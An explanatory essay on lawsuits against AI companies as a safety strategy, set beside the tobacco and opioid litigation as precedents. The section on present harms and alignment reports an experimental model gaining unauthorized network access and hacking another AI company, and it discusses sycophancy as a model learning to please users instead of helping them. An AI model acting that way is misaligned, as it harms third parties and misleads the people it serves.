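# Harm lawsuits as a strategy for AI safety

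## How is a lawsuit supposed to make AI safer?

Harm lawsuits against AI companies are civil cases in which people who say an AI product injured them, or state officials acting for the public, ask a court to hold the company responsible. Since 2024, families and US states have filed dozens of them, most against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and some against Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. The plaintiffs usually want compensation. Many of the lawyers and campaigners behind them also expect the suits to make AI companies safer in general, and some hope the suits will reduce the danger that very capable systems escape human control. A "theory of change" is campaigners' term for an account of the steps by which an action should produce the result they want.

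Supporters' first argument is that other methods have failed. Meetali Jain, a former human rights lawyer who runs the nonprofit Tech Justice Law, has had a part in nearly half of the private suits. She thinks bad publicity and new laws requiring safeguards have not worked well enough, so the courts are the remaining option, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, gave a similar reason when he sued OpenAI in October 2026. He told Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, that Congress had more than 150 bills before it and that most had not received even a committee vote. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that helped launch cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, has a broader aim. Its *Policy in Action* says it wants the cases to set precedents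 for how the legal system regulates AI as a whole.

Some lawyers who favor such suits expect less of them. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung treat tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue for compensation, as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. They would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one.

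### One case, from injury to outcome

Sam Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, died in May 2025 after a night of drinking and drug use. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, then discovered that ChatGPT had been giving him detailed advice about drugs. She took the story to a local news site, hoping to warn other people and alert OpenAI. Jain contacted her soon after and argued that the publicity had not made the company change course, but that a lawsuit could. Turner-Scott and her husband hesitated, then sued in a California state court in 2026.

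A case opens with a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and ties them to legal claims. The broadest of these claims is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts weigh how foreseeable and how grave the harm was against the burden of preventing it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality in which a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Product liability, a maker's responsibility for injuries from a defective product, depends more on the product than on the maker's conduct. Some states hold makers of defective products liable even if they took every reasonable care, a rule called strict liability. A plaintiff may allege a design defect, meaning a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided, or a failure to warn users of a risk the maker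 knew or should have known about. The Scotts allege that OpenAI rushed out the GPT-4o model without proper safety testing, and that the model's sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them) was a design defect that foreseeably harmed their son.

The company usually answers with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff should lose even if every alleged fact is true. Social media companies won at this stage for years, relying on the First Amendment and on Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that this pattern has shifted. Megan Garcia brought the first suit over a chatbot user's death, against Character.AI and Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead in May 2025.

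If a lawsuit survives the motion to dismiss, discovery begins, and each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. This process is slow and contentious. A Knight-Georgetown Institute review of technology suits (2025) covers disputes over which data a company must preserve, how much a plaintiff may reasonably demand, and what the company can withhold as confidential advice from its lawyers.

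When many plaintiffs bring similar claims, courts often put the cases before one judge and hold a few test trials, called bellwethers, to help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. California has grouped most of the private suits against OpenAI this way. Each plaintiff still has to prove a separate injury, so the two sides fight over the choice of test cases. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that in the Los Angeles litigation over social media, which includes thousands of suits, the plaintiffs' lawyer asked to try the second and third cases together, and a lawyer for Meta replied that they were "fundamentally different."

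Most cases never reach a jury. Garcia's settled before trial. A jury that finds for the plaintiff can award compensatory damages, which cover the loss, and sometimes also punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. A judge can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. The Scotts have asked for one that would pause ChatGPT Health, a service to which users can upload their medical records. The losing side may then appeal. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that a case often takes several years, and sometimes decades, to go from filing to final judgment. The families suing OpenAI are a long way from a final judgment. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described them as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible at all.

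### When a state sues

An attorney general suit is a case that a state's chief lawyer brings, usually under consumer protection law. Eight states filed such suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida in June. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety for a harmful product (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The Scotts, who are suing privately, must connect ChatGPT's answers to one death, while a state alleging deception generally has to show that the company misled consumers. The state therefore avoids much of the argument over what caused a particular tragedy.

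Attorneys general can also demand records before they sue. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, asking among other things about sycophancy and how the company keeps people engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Attorneys general also represent their state's whole population. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, told Opsahl that Iowa law lets her act for every resident the company has hurt, which is one reason the eight states filed separately, each under its own statutes. Nebraska's attorney general wanted Nebraska parents on the jury.

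### Five channels from a suit to a safer product

The most familiar way a lawsuit could make AI safer is by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot causes $100 million of injury a year, and removing it would cost $30 million. A company that had to pay for every injury would remove the flaw. If it has to pay for only a tenth of that injury, its expected bill is $10 million and keeping the flaw is cheaper. In principle, punitive damages can close the gap by charging the company enough in the few successful cases to cover the harm it would otherwise not pay for.

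For this to work, plaintiffs have to prove causation, and Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that they can. He said in The Star that most of the suits allege complex psychological effects, and that isolating a single cause is "just not possible in most cases." The payouts must also be large enough to matter to the defendant. A California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google in a 2026 social media case, which would be trivial for OpenAI, a company that eWeek reported might go public at a value of nearly $1 trillion. Five thousand such verdicts would come to $30 billion, so the financial pressure depends heavily on how many more plaintiffs follow the first few. Chapman and colleagues conclude from tobacco, pharmaceutical and e-cigarette litigation that money alone is unlikely to improve safety much, since companies can absorb the payments. They are not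 neutral, because Jain is a co-author and the argument supports the injunctions her clients request, but they reviewed nearly 100 earlier settlements and orders.

Discovery can also bring internal documents into the open, where journalists, regulators and other plaintiffs can use them. A company may fear that more than the damages. This only works if someone inside the company wrote the risk down, nobody has deleted the record and the plaintiff knows what to ask for. Whistleblowers can help with the last of these by teaching litigators the internal vocabulary to search for, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Information Asymmetry Inhibits Efforts for Big Tech Accountability*. The documents must also become public. Judges often let companies keep what they hand over confidential, at least until trial, and a settlement before trial can keep it confidential permanently. Van der Merwe and colleagues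 also point out that a company that fears discovery may choose not to investigate its own risks.

A court can directly order changes to the product. It may ban a feature, require safer default settings or appoint an independent monitor with power to inspect records and interview staff. The parties can agree to similar terms in a consent judgment, a settlement that the court enters as its own order so that it can punish a breach. An order that names one feature of one model may have little effect after the next release, and one that only tells a company to be careful is hard to enforce. Someone also has to monitor compliance for years, and Chapman and colleagues think attorneys general and regulators are better suited to that than private plaintiffs. They advise against relying on compulsory staff training, a standard item in privacy settlements that has done little by itself to change how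 companies operate. Orders restricting chatbots also face a constitutional obstacle. OpenAI has argued in one case that an order to stop ChatGPT discussing self-harm would violate the First Amendment.

Strategic litigation differs from ordinary litigation in that it aims to set precedent. Dutz (2025), in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, models a litigator who chooses cases for their effect on later ones, and asks whether it could ever make sense to bring a case that the litigator is sure to lose. A ruling that a chatbot is a product, for example, would help later plaintiffs in the same courts. But a trial judge's opinion may persuade other judges without binding them. Binding precedent comes from appeals courts, so a case has to reach one without settling first. The case also has to be strong, because a weak suit against an AI company could make later ones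 harder to win. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, has studied a similar risk in suits alleging that COVID-19 began in a laboratory in Wuhan. Courts have been dismissing these suits, and LASST warns that some of the written opinions could make it much harder to hold anyone accountable for even grossly irresponsible pathogen research.

Last, suits may push legislators to act, either by publicizing injuries or by creating so much uncertainty that companies ask for clear rules. Consolidated cases have already energized technology policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*. This route works only if the new law raises the standard of care, and it might not. A legislature under pressure from both sides can protect companies from lawsuits in exchange for complying with weaker rules. California's SB 813,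 for example, proposed shielding developers from liability if they met standards set by third parties. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that Congress should take over in any case, because judges lack the technical knowledge to set rules for AI and the rules will differ in each of the fifty states. Van der Merwe and colleagues see an advantage in spreading decisions across many courts, because an industry will find them harder to capture than one agency.

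### Who pays, and who decides

Few bereaved families could pay for years of litigation against one of the richest companies in the world. Their lawyers typically work for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers and nothing if the client loses. This arrangement makes the suits possible, but it also affects which ones are filed. A firm that depends on recoveries for its income will look for grave injuries with good evidence and pass over harms that are slight for each person or hard to value in money.

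States also hire private firms on contingency. On April 29, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked the state's Executive Council for permission to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave on contingency to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it (*Retention of Special Counsel*, 2026). The office cited the heavy demands of discovery and the novelty of the claims, which no court had yet taken to judgment. Iowa sued in October.

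By default, state law limits what such a firm can earn. The Iowa Code's *Transparency in Private Attorney Contracts* caps the fee at 25% of the first $10 million recovered, with the percentage falling in steps to 5% of everything above $25 million, and sets a total cap of $50 million. The firm could collect at most $8.5 million on a recovery of $100 million, and would hit the total cap at $930 million. It therefore earns little by holding out for a larger sum, and nothing by holding out for a monitor or a safer design unless that change also brings in money. The statute guards against this by requiring a government attorney to run the case, with the power to veto the firm's decisions, and by letting only the state decide to settle.

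Nonprofits have a different motive. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes the group's work as public-interest litigation, and the group files many of its cases jointly with private firms. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) calls LASST the first nonprofit of its kind "dedicated to the safe development of artificial intelligence." LASST relies on donors, and much of its work, such as filing amicus briefs (arguments that an outsider submits to a court) and requesting public records, needs no injured client.

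Once there is a client, though, American rules of professional conduct let the client decide whether to settle, even if the lawyer took the case to advance a cause. Suppose a company offers a grieving family a large sum on condition that the terms and the documents stay secret. The lawyer has to tell the family about the offer and accept it if they say yes, even if the case was the best available chance of an appellate ruling. A company facing many suits has good reason to make that offer in the cases it is most likely to lose. Lawyers can look for clients who share their aims. Turner-Scott seems to be one, since she went public before she had a lawyer, but her first reaction to the idea of suing was that in many lawsuits "it's just the lawyers who win."

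### Present harms and alignment

These suits are almost entirely about present harms, meaning injuries that AI products have allegedly already caused, such as by encouraging suicide or delusion. People who worry about losing control of AI care most about alignment research, which is work on making systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are very capable or nobody is watching. A company can do a great deal to reduce present harms without doing any alignment research. For example, age checks and parental controls may well save lives, but they wouldn't help anyone determine whether a more powerful model can be trusted.

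The two overlap in places. Sycophancy is a plausible example, since a model that learns to please its users instead of helping them has learned the wrong goal, and the same fault could matter more in a system with more power. A clearer example came in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to several computer networks and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Fifteen states demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026) and told the company to keep every document about the incident (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Iowa's October complaint includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The state suits also accuse the company of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, though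 Bernard and Hendrix make clear that the complaints center on children and misleading claims of safety.

Some scholars want lawsuits to target catastrophic risk directly. The law professor Gabriel Weil, for example, proposes that when a smaller accident could have become a catastrophe, punitive damages should reflect that larger harm. The usual, less direct hope is that companies that pay for the harms of today's chatbots will become more careful about everything they build. It is unclear whether pressure over present harms leads AI companies to do more alignment research or pulls staff and money away from it, and whether the changes plaintiffs win last after the case ends.

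## What did the tobacco lawsuits change?

Smokers began suing American cigarette makers in 1954, and for forty years the companies won almost every time. In 1998, the same companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion and to give up much of their advertising. Americans now smoke less than half as many cigarettes as they did then. The settlement accounts for only part of that decline. The states spent most of the money on things other than reducing smoking.

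### Why smokers lost and the states got paid

Tobacco companies usually argued that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke anyway. According to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, they also deliberately forced needless costs on plaintiffs, so that very few of the people made ill by cigarettes ever went to court. When a jury sided with a smoker, the companies could get the verdict overturned on appeal, the reference publisher EBSCO reports.

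In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued thirteen tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers' illnesses through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The companies' old defense, that smokers had chosen to smoke, did not fit a claim for the state's own costs. Dozens of states followed with similar suits. Lester and Cork, in *A Complex Achievement*, describe this as a shift of attention from the smoker's responsibility to the industry's. The encyclopedia entry *Settlement, Tobacco* attributes the shift partly to secret company documents that became public during these years.

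The states' legal position was weaker than it may appear, and none of their cases reached a verdict. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, point out that the states still had to prove the wrongdoing that individual smokers had failed to prove, and that their claim for lost money was more novel than an ordinary injury claim. The companies could also argue that smoking saved money because smokers die younger. Viscusi had estimated that the savings on pensions and nursing home care exceeded smokers' medical bills and other costs by 32 cents a pack. Mississippi called this argument "ghoulish" and asked the court to bar it before the companies had made it. Iowa and Alabama both received a share of the settlement, although a court threw out Iowa's case and Alabama never filed one.

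The tobacco companies had a financial reason to settle. Viscusi and Hersch note that the companies' share prices rose on signs of a deal. The companies had an excellent record in lawsuits brought by individual smokers, and investors expected a settlement with the states to remove the main threat.

In a Florida class action (one suit on behalf of a whole group), a jury found in 1999 that cigarettes were addictive, that they caused 20 diseases and that the companies had conspired to hide the dangers. The state's supreme court later threw out $145 billion in punitive damages and broke up the class, but it let former members rely on the jury's findings in their own suits. About 8,000 people sued. By the end of 2013, plaintiffs had won 71 of the 105 trials, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services. The findings helped later plaintiffs much as strategic litigators hope a precedent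 will, but they helped only Floridians, and the original suit had been filed in 1994.

### What the companies agreed to

A more ambitious deal came first and failed. In June 1997 the states and the companies agreed on terms that needed an act of Congress. The resulting bill would have set aside $2.5 billion a year for tobacco prevention and given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad power over cigarettes. It would also have fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten. In return, the companies wanted protection from class actions and punitive damages. Late drafts dropped that protection and raised the payments, so the companies withdrew and the bill did not pass. Congress reused some of the bill's language in 2009, when it gave the FDA authority over tobacco.

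The attorneys general went back to the companies and settled for less. The Master Settlement Agreement of November 23, 1998 covered 46 states, several territories and the four largest cigarette makers. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately for a total of $36.8 billion. The companies promised the other states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, with payments continuing for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. More than 40 smaller companies joined later. The Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement* explains that the states gave up their own claims but not those of their citizens, so individual smokers could keep suing.

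The companies also agreed to stop targeting young people and to stop using cartoons, advertising on billboards and public transport, paying for placement in films, and selling merchandise with cigarette brands on it. They dissolved two trade associations and promised not to lobby against measures to reduce youth smoking. Some of these concessions required little change. For example, R.J. Reynolds had retired Joe Camel, the most famous cartoon in cigarette advertising, the year before.

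Because the companies accepted these limits by contract, they cannot now challenge them as unconstitutional, according to the National Association of Attorneys General in *The Master Settlement Agreement*. A settlement over chatbots could likewise avoid the First Amendment objection that OpenAI has raised against a restriction a court might impose.

The agreement also paid $250 million over ten years for a new anti-smoking foundation, the American Legacy Foundation (now the Truth Initiative), and $1.45 billion over five years for public education. The failed bill would have made the education money permanent.

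### Forty-five cents a pack

The settlement's annual payments reduced smoking mainly by raising prices, because the negotiators tied them to cigarette sales. If sales drop by 10%, the payment drops by about 9.8%. Each extra pack therefore costs the company more, just as it would under a tax. Viscusi and Hersch put the charge at 33 cents a pack for 2004 to 2007, or 40 cents including the four separate settlements. With a lump sum for past misconduct, the companies would have owed the same amount however many cigarettes they sold, and competition would have made it hard to pass on to customers. States also passed laws that charged companies outside the agreement a similar amount, so that they couldn't undercut the companies that had signed.

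The manufacturers raised prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after the settlement. Cutler, Gruber and colleagues (2000), in *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*, count this as a 20% increase, which implies that a pack went from a little over $2 to nearly $2.50. To predict the effect on smoking they used the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. A review of earlier research had suggested a figure of −0.4:

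change in sales = −0.4 × 20% = −8%

Cigarette sales fell by about 6.5% in 1999. Cutler and colleagues didn't expect the advertising limits to reduce smoking further, because billboards and transit ads had made up only 6.3% of the industry's advertising spending in 1996 and the companies could move that money elsewhere. They did expect anti-smoking advertising to help, and estimated that the settlement would eventually cut smoking by 11 to 13%.

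In their analysis, Massachusetts would receive about $4 billion in payments by 2025, while the extra years of life for its residents would be worth perhaps $60 billion. The state had hired the authors as experts in its case, which gave them some reason to view the outcome favorably, but they stated their assumptions clearly enough for others to test.

Smokers bore most of the cost of the settlement payments, which worked like a tax on each pack. Evans, Ringel and Stech estimate that for every dollar a cigarette tax raises, the companies lose only 8 cents in profit before tax. The payments also didn't reward companies for making safer products, which is how liability is usually supposed to deter harm. Viscusi and Hersch point out that a new company selling a completely safe cigarette would have owed the same amount per pack. This hardly mattered for cigarettes, because the goal was to sell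 fewer of them. A similar charge on chatbots would reduce their use without giving anyone a reason to make them safer.

### How much of the decline came from the settlement

The price effect may have been smaller than Cutler and colleagues thought. Levy and Meara used the records of nearly 10 million births between 1996 and early 2000 in *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking* (2005). About 13% of pregnant women smoked before the settlement, and earlier research implied that the price rise would cut this by 7 to 21%. Levy and Meara compared smoking before and after November 1998, allowing for the existing trend, and found a drop of only 0.3 percentage points, or a little over 2%. The drop among pregnant teenagers was twice as large. Prices rose across the whole country at once, so they had no comparison group. But the true effect could match the predictions only if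 smoking had been about to rise sharply without the settlement, as the NBER's *Did the 1998 Master Settlement Affect Prenatal Smoking?* (2011) explains. Women who still smoked during pregnancy in 1998 may have been unusually hard to persuade.

Research on adults in general is also mixed. Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*, used a national sample from 1990 to 2002 and concluded that the settlements worked mainly by raising prices. But a study of later, larger tax increases, summarized for the Cato Institute, found a price elasticity for adults of only −0.065, which means a 20% price rise would cut smoking by 1.3%.

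Smoking fell much more over the long run, but the settlement probably caused only part of the drop. The National Association of Attorneys General says that cigarette consumption fell by more than 50% between 1998 and 2019, and that smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. But teen smoking had risen by about a third between 1991 and 1997, according to Gruber, so some of the later fall may have been the end of an unusual surge. Adult smoking was already declining before the settlement. Even if the settlement cut smoking by the 11 to 13% that Cutler and colleagues predicted, that would be only about a quarter of the total drop in consumption.

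Smoking policy was also changing in other ways at the time. States had begun to restrict smoking in restaurants, hospitals and other places before the settlement. Shops got stricter about selling to minors. *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* estimates that a 25-point improvement in compliance discourages teenagers from smoking about as much as adding $2 to the price of a pack. State cigarette taxes rose by nearly 90% on average between 1998 and 2002.

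*Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (Trogdon and Sloan, 2006) compared changes across states and found that the litigation had itself helped push those taxes up. Flight attendants who sued over secondhand smoke also got the companies to support a ban on smoking on flights, which Congress then passed. Counting only the 45 cents therefore understates the lawsuits' effect, but nobody can reliably say how many of the later laws would have passed without them.

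### The "truth" campaign

The best evidence that the lawsuits did some good beyond raising cigarette prices comes from the new foundation's advertising. Its "truth" campaign began in 2000 and used the industry's past statements against it. In one commercial, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from tobacco.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of program evaluations, describes the two main studies of the campaign. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) used annual surveys of roughly 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12 to compare television markets where the ads ran more often with those where they ran less often. They adjusted for cigarette prices and state tobacco programs, among other factors. Smoking in these grades fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and they estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6%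 without the campaign. By that estimate, the ads accounted for about 22% of the decline, or some 300,000 fewer young smokers. A second study, in 2009, followed about 8,900 adolescents over several years and estimated that the campaign had resulted in roughly 456,000 fewer smokers by 2004.

These are large effects for an advertising campaign, but the markets also differed in other ways. The foundation's president, Cheryl Healton, co-authored the first study and is listed first on the conference version, *Evidence of a dose-response relationship* (Healton, Farrelly and colleagues).

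Later work raises doubts about how long the effect lasted. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,502 twelfth graders who had never smoked. Those who lived where "truth" and state ads ran most often were no less likely to be smoking at 19 or 20. The ads may have delayed smoking more than they prevented it, or 18 may be too late to start showing them. Colston and colleagues also warn that television ratings are becoming a less reliable measure of what young people see.

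Florida ran the original version of the campaign, and its experience suggests that such programs need steady funding. The state cut the program's budget from $78 million to $38.7 million, then to $7.1 million, and by 2003 to $1 million. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign in Florida*, which used repeated telephone surveys of 1,800 young people each, reports that smoking later rose among those aged 16 and over.

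### Where the money went

The preamble to the *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024 copy posted by R.J. Reynolds) refers to "significant funding for the advancement of public health," but the agreement did not require the states to spend the money that way. Between fiscal 2000 and 2005, the 46 states received $52.6 billion, including money borrowed against future payments. Viscusi and Hersch report that 3.5% of it went to tobacco control and almost a third to health programs of any kind. Tennessee used its whole share to balance its budget, and Kentucky set aside half of its share for economic assistance to tobacco farmers.

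State spending on tobacco prevention has stayed low. The states spent about $750 million in fiscal 2002 and $457 million in 2012, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. They will spend $728.6 million in fiscal 2026, less than in 2002 even before adjusting for inflation. According to the group's *Broken Promises to Our Children*, that is 3.4% of what the states will collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and 22% of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Only Maine spends the recommended amount. The ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke* quotes a judgment that the outcome was "a complete and utter failure in every sense." That seems fair about the spending, but it ignores the effect of the rise in cigarette prices, which did not depend on how the states used the money.

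The payments also gave states a reason to want the companies to stay in business. By 2005 states had raised $16 billion by selling bonds backed by future settlement money, giving up later income for immediate cash. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion in a class action by smokers, and the company faced a $12 billion bond to appeal. Investors feared that it would miss its next payment to the states, and the tobacco bonds fell 20% in value. The smokers' win made it harder for states to raise money. California cancelled a bond sale, and New York went ahead with a $4.2 billion sale only after promising to cover any shortfall from general revenue. Illinois's supreme court later overturned the verdict.

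A milder version of the same conflict came up in Maryland in 2026. Baltimore is suing tobacco companies over environmental damage, and the companies argued that they could deduct anything they owed the city from their payments to the state. On November 2, the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland announced in *Attorney General Brown Secures First-in-the-Nation Ruling Protecting Maryland's Tobacco Settlement Funds* that a Baltimore court had ruled against the companies. If the companies had won, a successful suit by the city would have taken money from the state's health programs.

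### How the companies adapted

The marketing limits steeply reduced spending on outdoor, transit, newspaper and magazine advertising. But the companies' total marketing budget went up, because they began spending heavily to offset the settlement's price rise. Promotional allowances and price discounts grew from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $10.6 billion in 2005, in constant dollars. By then, discounts, coupons and offers such as two packs for the price of one made up 93% of all marketing spending. Viscusi and Hersch think it is misleading to cite the larger total as proof that the limits failed, as critics often do, because a discount is a price cut and not an advertisement. The discounts still weakened the settlement, because the price rise was the part that discouraged smoking.

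The companies' promises covered the tobacco products and advertising of 1998. E-cigarettes arrived later, and brands such as Juul promoted them on Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. More than 1.6 million of the 2.25 million young Americans who use tobacco products now use e-cigarettes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. In Texas, 3.4% of high school students smoke and 14.4% vape. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth from 1991 to 2022* concludes that e-cigarettes are unlikely to have undermined the decline in smoking. Still, a new product got around many of the old restrictions in only about a decade, and the tobacco industry changes far more slowly than AI does.

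### The racketeering case

The federal government brought its own case in 1999, under a racketeering law that Congress had written to fight organized crime. Unlike the states, it took the case to judgment. On August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the health effects of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and their marketing to young people.

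Kessler had limited power to act on her findings. The racketeering law let her prevent future violations, but an appeals court had already ruled that the government could not use it to recover the companies' past profits. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking.

The companies appealed. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The two sides then spent years arguing over the wording of the corrective statements. In 2015 the appeals court rejected an introduction saying that the companies had deliberately deceived the public, because it dealt with past wrongs instead of preventing new ones. The first statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, eleven years after the ruling, and signs in shops followed in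 2023.

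## What did the opioid lawsuits change?

Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, first promised to reform in 2007. In 2020 it agreed to plead guilty to a conspiracy that began around the time of that promise. Cities, counties and states have won settlements worth more than $50 billion from Purdue and the rest of the opioid industry. These settlements limit how the money can be spent more strictly than the tobacco settlement did. But opioid prescribing had fallen by nearly half before most of the payments began.

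### The 2007 plea

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud. Its sales staff had told doctors, without supporting medical research, that the drug was less addictive and less likely to be abused than other painkillers. They had also told some doctors that abusers would find the drug harder to extract from a tablet, although Purdue's own study had found that abusers could extract about 68% of it. The company and three executives agreed to pay $634.5 million, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia announced in *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007).

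The penalties left the business intact. The executives got three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, according to testimony before the Senate Judiciary Committee. John Brownlee, the US attorney in charge, told Corporate Crime Reporter that a guilty plea by Purdue Pharma itself would have ended Medicare coverage of OxyContin, and that prosecutors did not want to end it.

Purdue Pharma signed a five-year *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for federal health programs. The company had to keep a compliance officer who reported to the board and not to the company's chief lawyer. It also had to give staff at least two hours of training and design bonuses that didn't reward improper sales tactics.

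Purdue later admitted that it had conspired to defraud the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) from about May 2007 until March 2017, which covers all five years of the agreement. Its sales representatives had to report doctors who showed signs of illegal prescribing, such as long lines of patients or very short visits. Managers reviewed the reports and put some doctors on a do-not-visit list called "Region Zero." But when Purdue gave the DEA sales figures to support its manufacturing quota, it did not reveal that doctors on the list had written more than 1.4 million OxyContin prescriptions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2020). Purdue also admitted paying two doctors to prescribe more of its opioids. It paid a medical records company $959,700 for services that included on-screen prompts about pain treatment, partly to increase sales.

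Other accusations remain unproven. In *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, approved a 2013 sales campaign aimed at doctors who were already writing 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as their peers. The compliance agreement had expired in 2012.

Purdue's own staff had identified the suspect doctors, but the company kept that information from the regulator. Purdue might have behaved even worse without the agreement, but an order telling an AI company to investigate its own incidents could fail in the same way unless someone outside the company sees the results.

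### Thousands of suits, one theory

Thousands of local governments and Native American tribes sued the companies that made, distributed and sold opioids. A panel of federal judges sent the federal cases to one court in Cleveland for shared discovery and bellwether (test) trials, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation.

Some 3,000 of the government suits centered on public nuisance, a claim that someone has unreasonably harmed a right shared by the public, according to *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson* (Miller, 2021). An injured patient would have had to show why a drug company was to blame despite the doctor's prescription, the regulators' approval and perhaps the patient's own misuse of the drug. A county could instead point to the condition of the whole community and ask for "abatement," money to repair the problem through treatment centers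 and similar programs, without proving each resident's loss. The states had used a similar approach against tobacco companies.

The litigation also made a large amount of data public. In 2019 a federal appeals court sided with news organizations that were seeking DEA shipping records the plaintiffs had obtained. The Washington Post then reported that companies had distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, and published the figures for each county.

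### Verdicts that did not last

Oklahoma's lawsuit was the first to go to trial. Johnson & Johnson was the only defendant left, and public nuisance was the only remaining claim. After a 33-day trial without a jury in 2019, a judge ordered the company to pay $572 million, enough to fund one year of the state's abatement plan. He later cut this to $465 million because of a calculation error, according to Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Sets Aside $465 Million Public Nuisance Opioid Verdict* (2021). In November 2021 the state's supreme court threw out the award by five votes to one. The Network for Public Health Law's *Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* gives as one reason that the company had no control over its pills after selling them to distributors.

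In Ohio, a federal jury found CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable to two counties for public nuisance, and in August 2022 the judge awarded $650 million. The pharmacies appealed, and the appeals court asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law still allowed the claim. In December 2024 the Ohio court ruled that it did not. Court News Ohio's *Public Nuisance Lawsuits Cannot Be Pursued Against Pharmacies Selling Prescription Opioids* explains that in 2007 the state legislature abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products, partly in response to a case Cincinnati had brought over guns. Two justices thought the counties could still seek abatement money because, in their view, the statute covered only claims for compensation.

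Baltimore rejected the national settlements and sued on its own. A jury awarded it $266 million against two distributors in November 2024, and a judge reduced this to $152 million. In April 2026 Maryland's highest court vacated the award. It had ruled a month earlier that licensed companies could not be liable for a public nuisance over the misuse of legal drugs. Baltimore had already collected settlements worth about $400 million from other companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026).

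Governments lost a trial against three opioid distributors in West Virginia in 2022, but a federal appeals court revived the case in October 2025, holding that the state's law allows nuisance claims over the excessive distribution of opioids. The governments are seeking $2.5 billion for abatement (JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit*, 2025).

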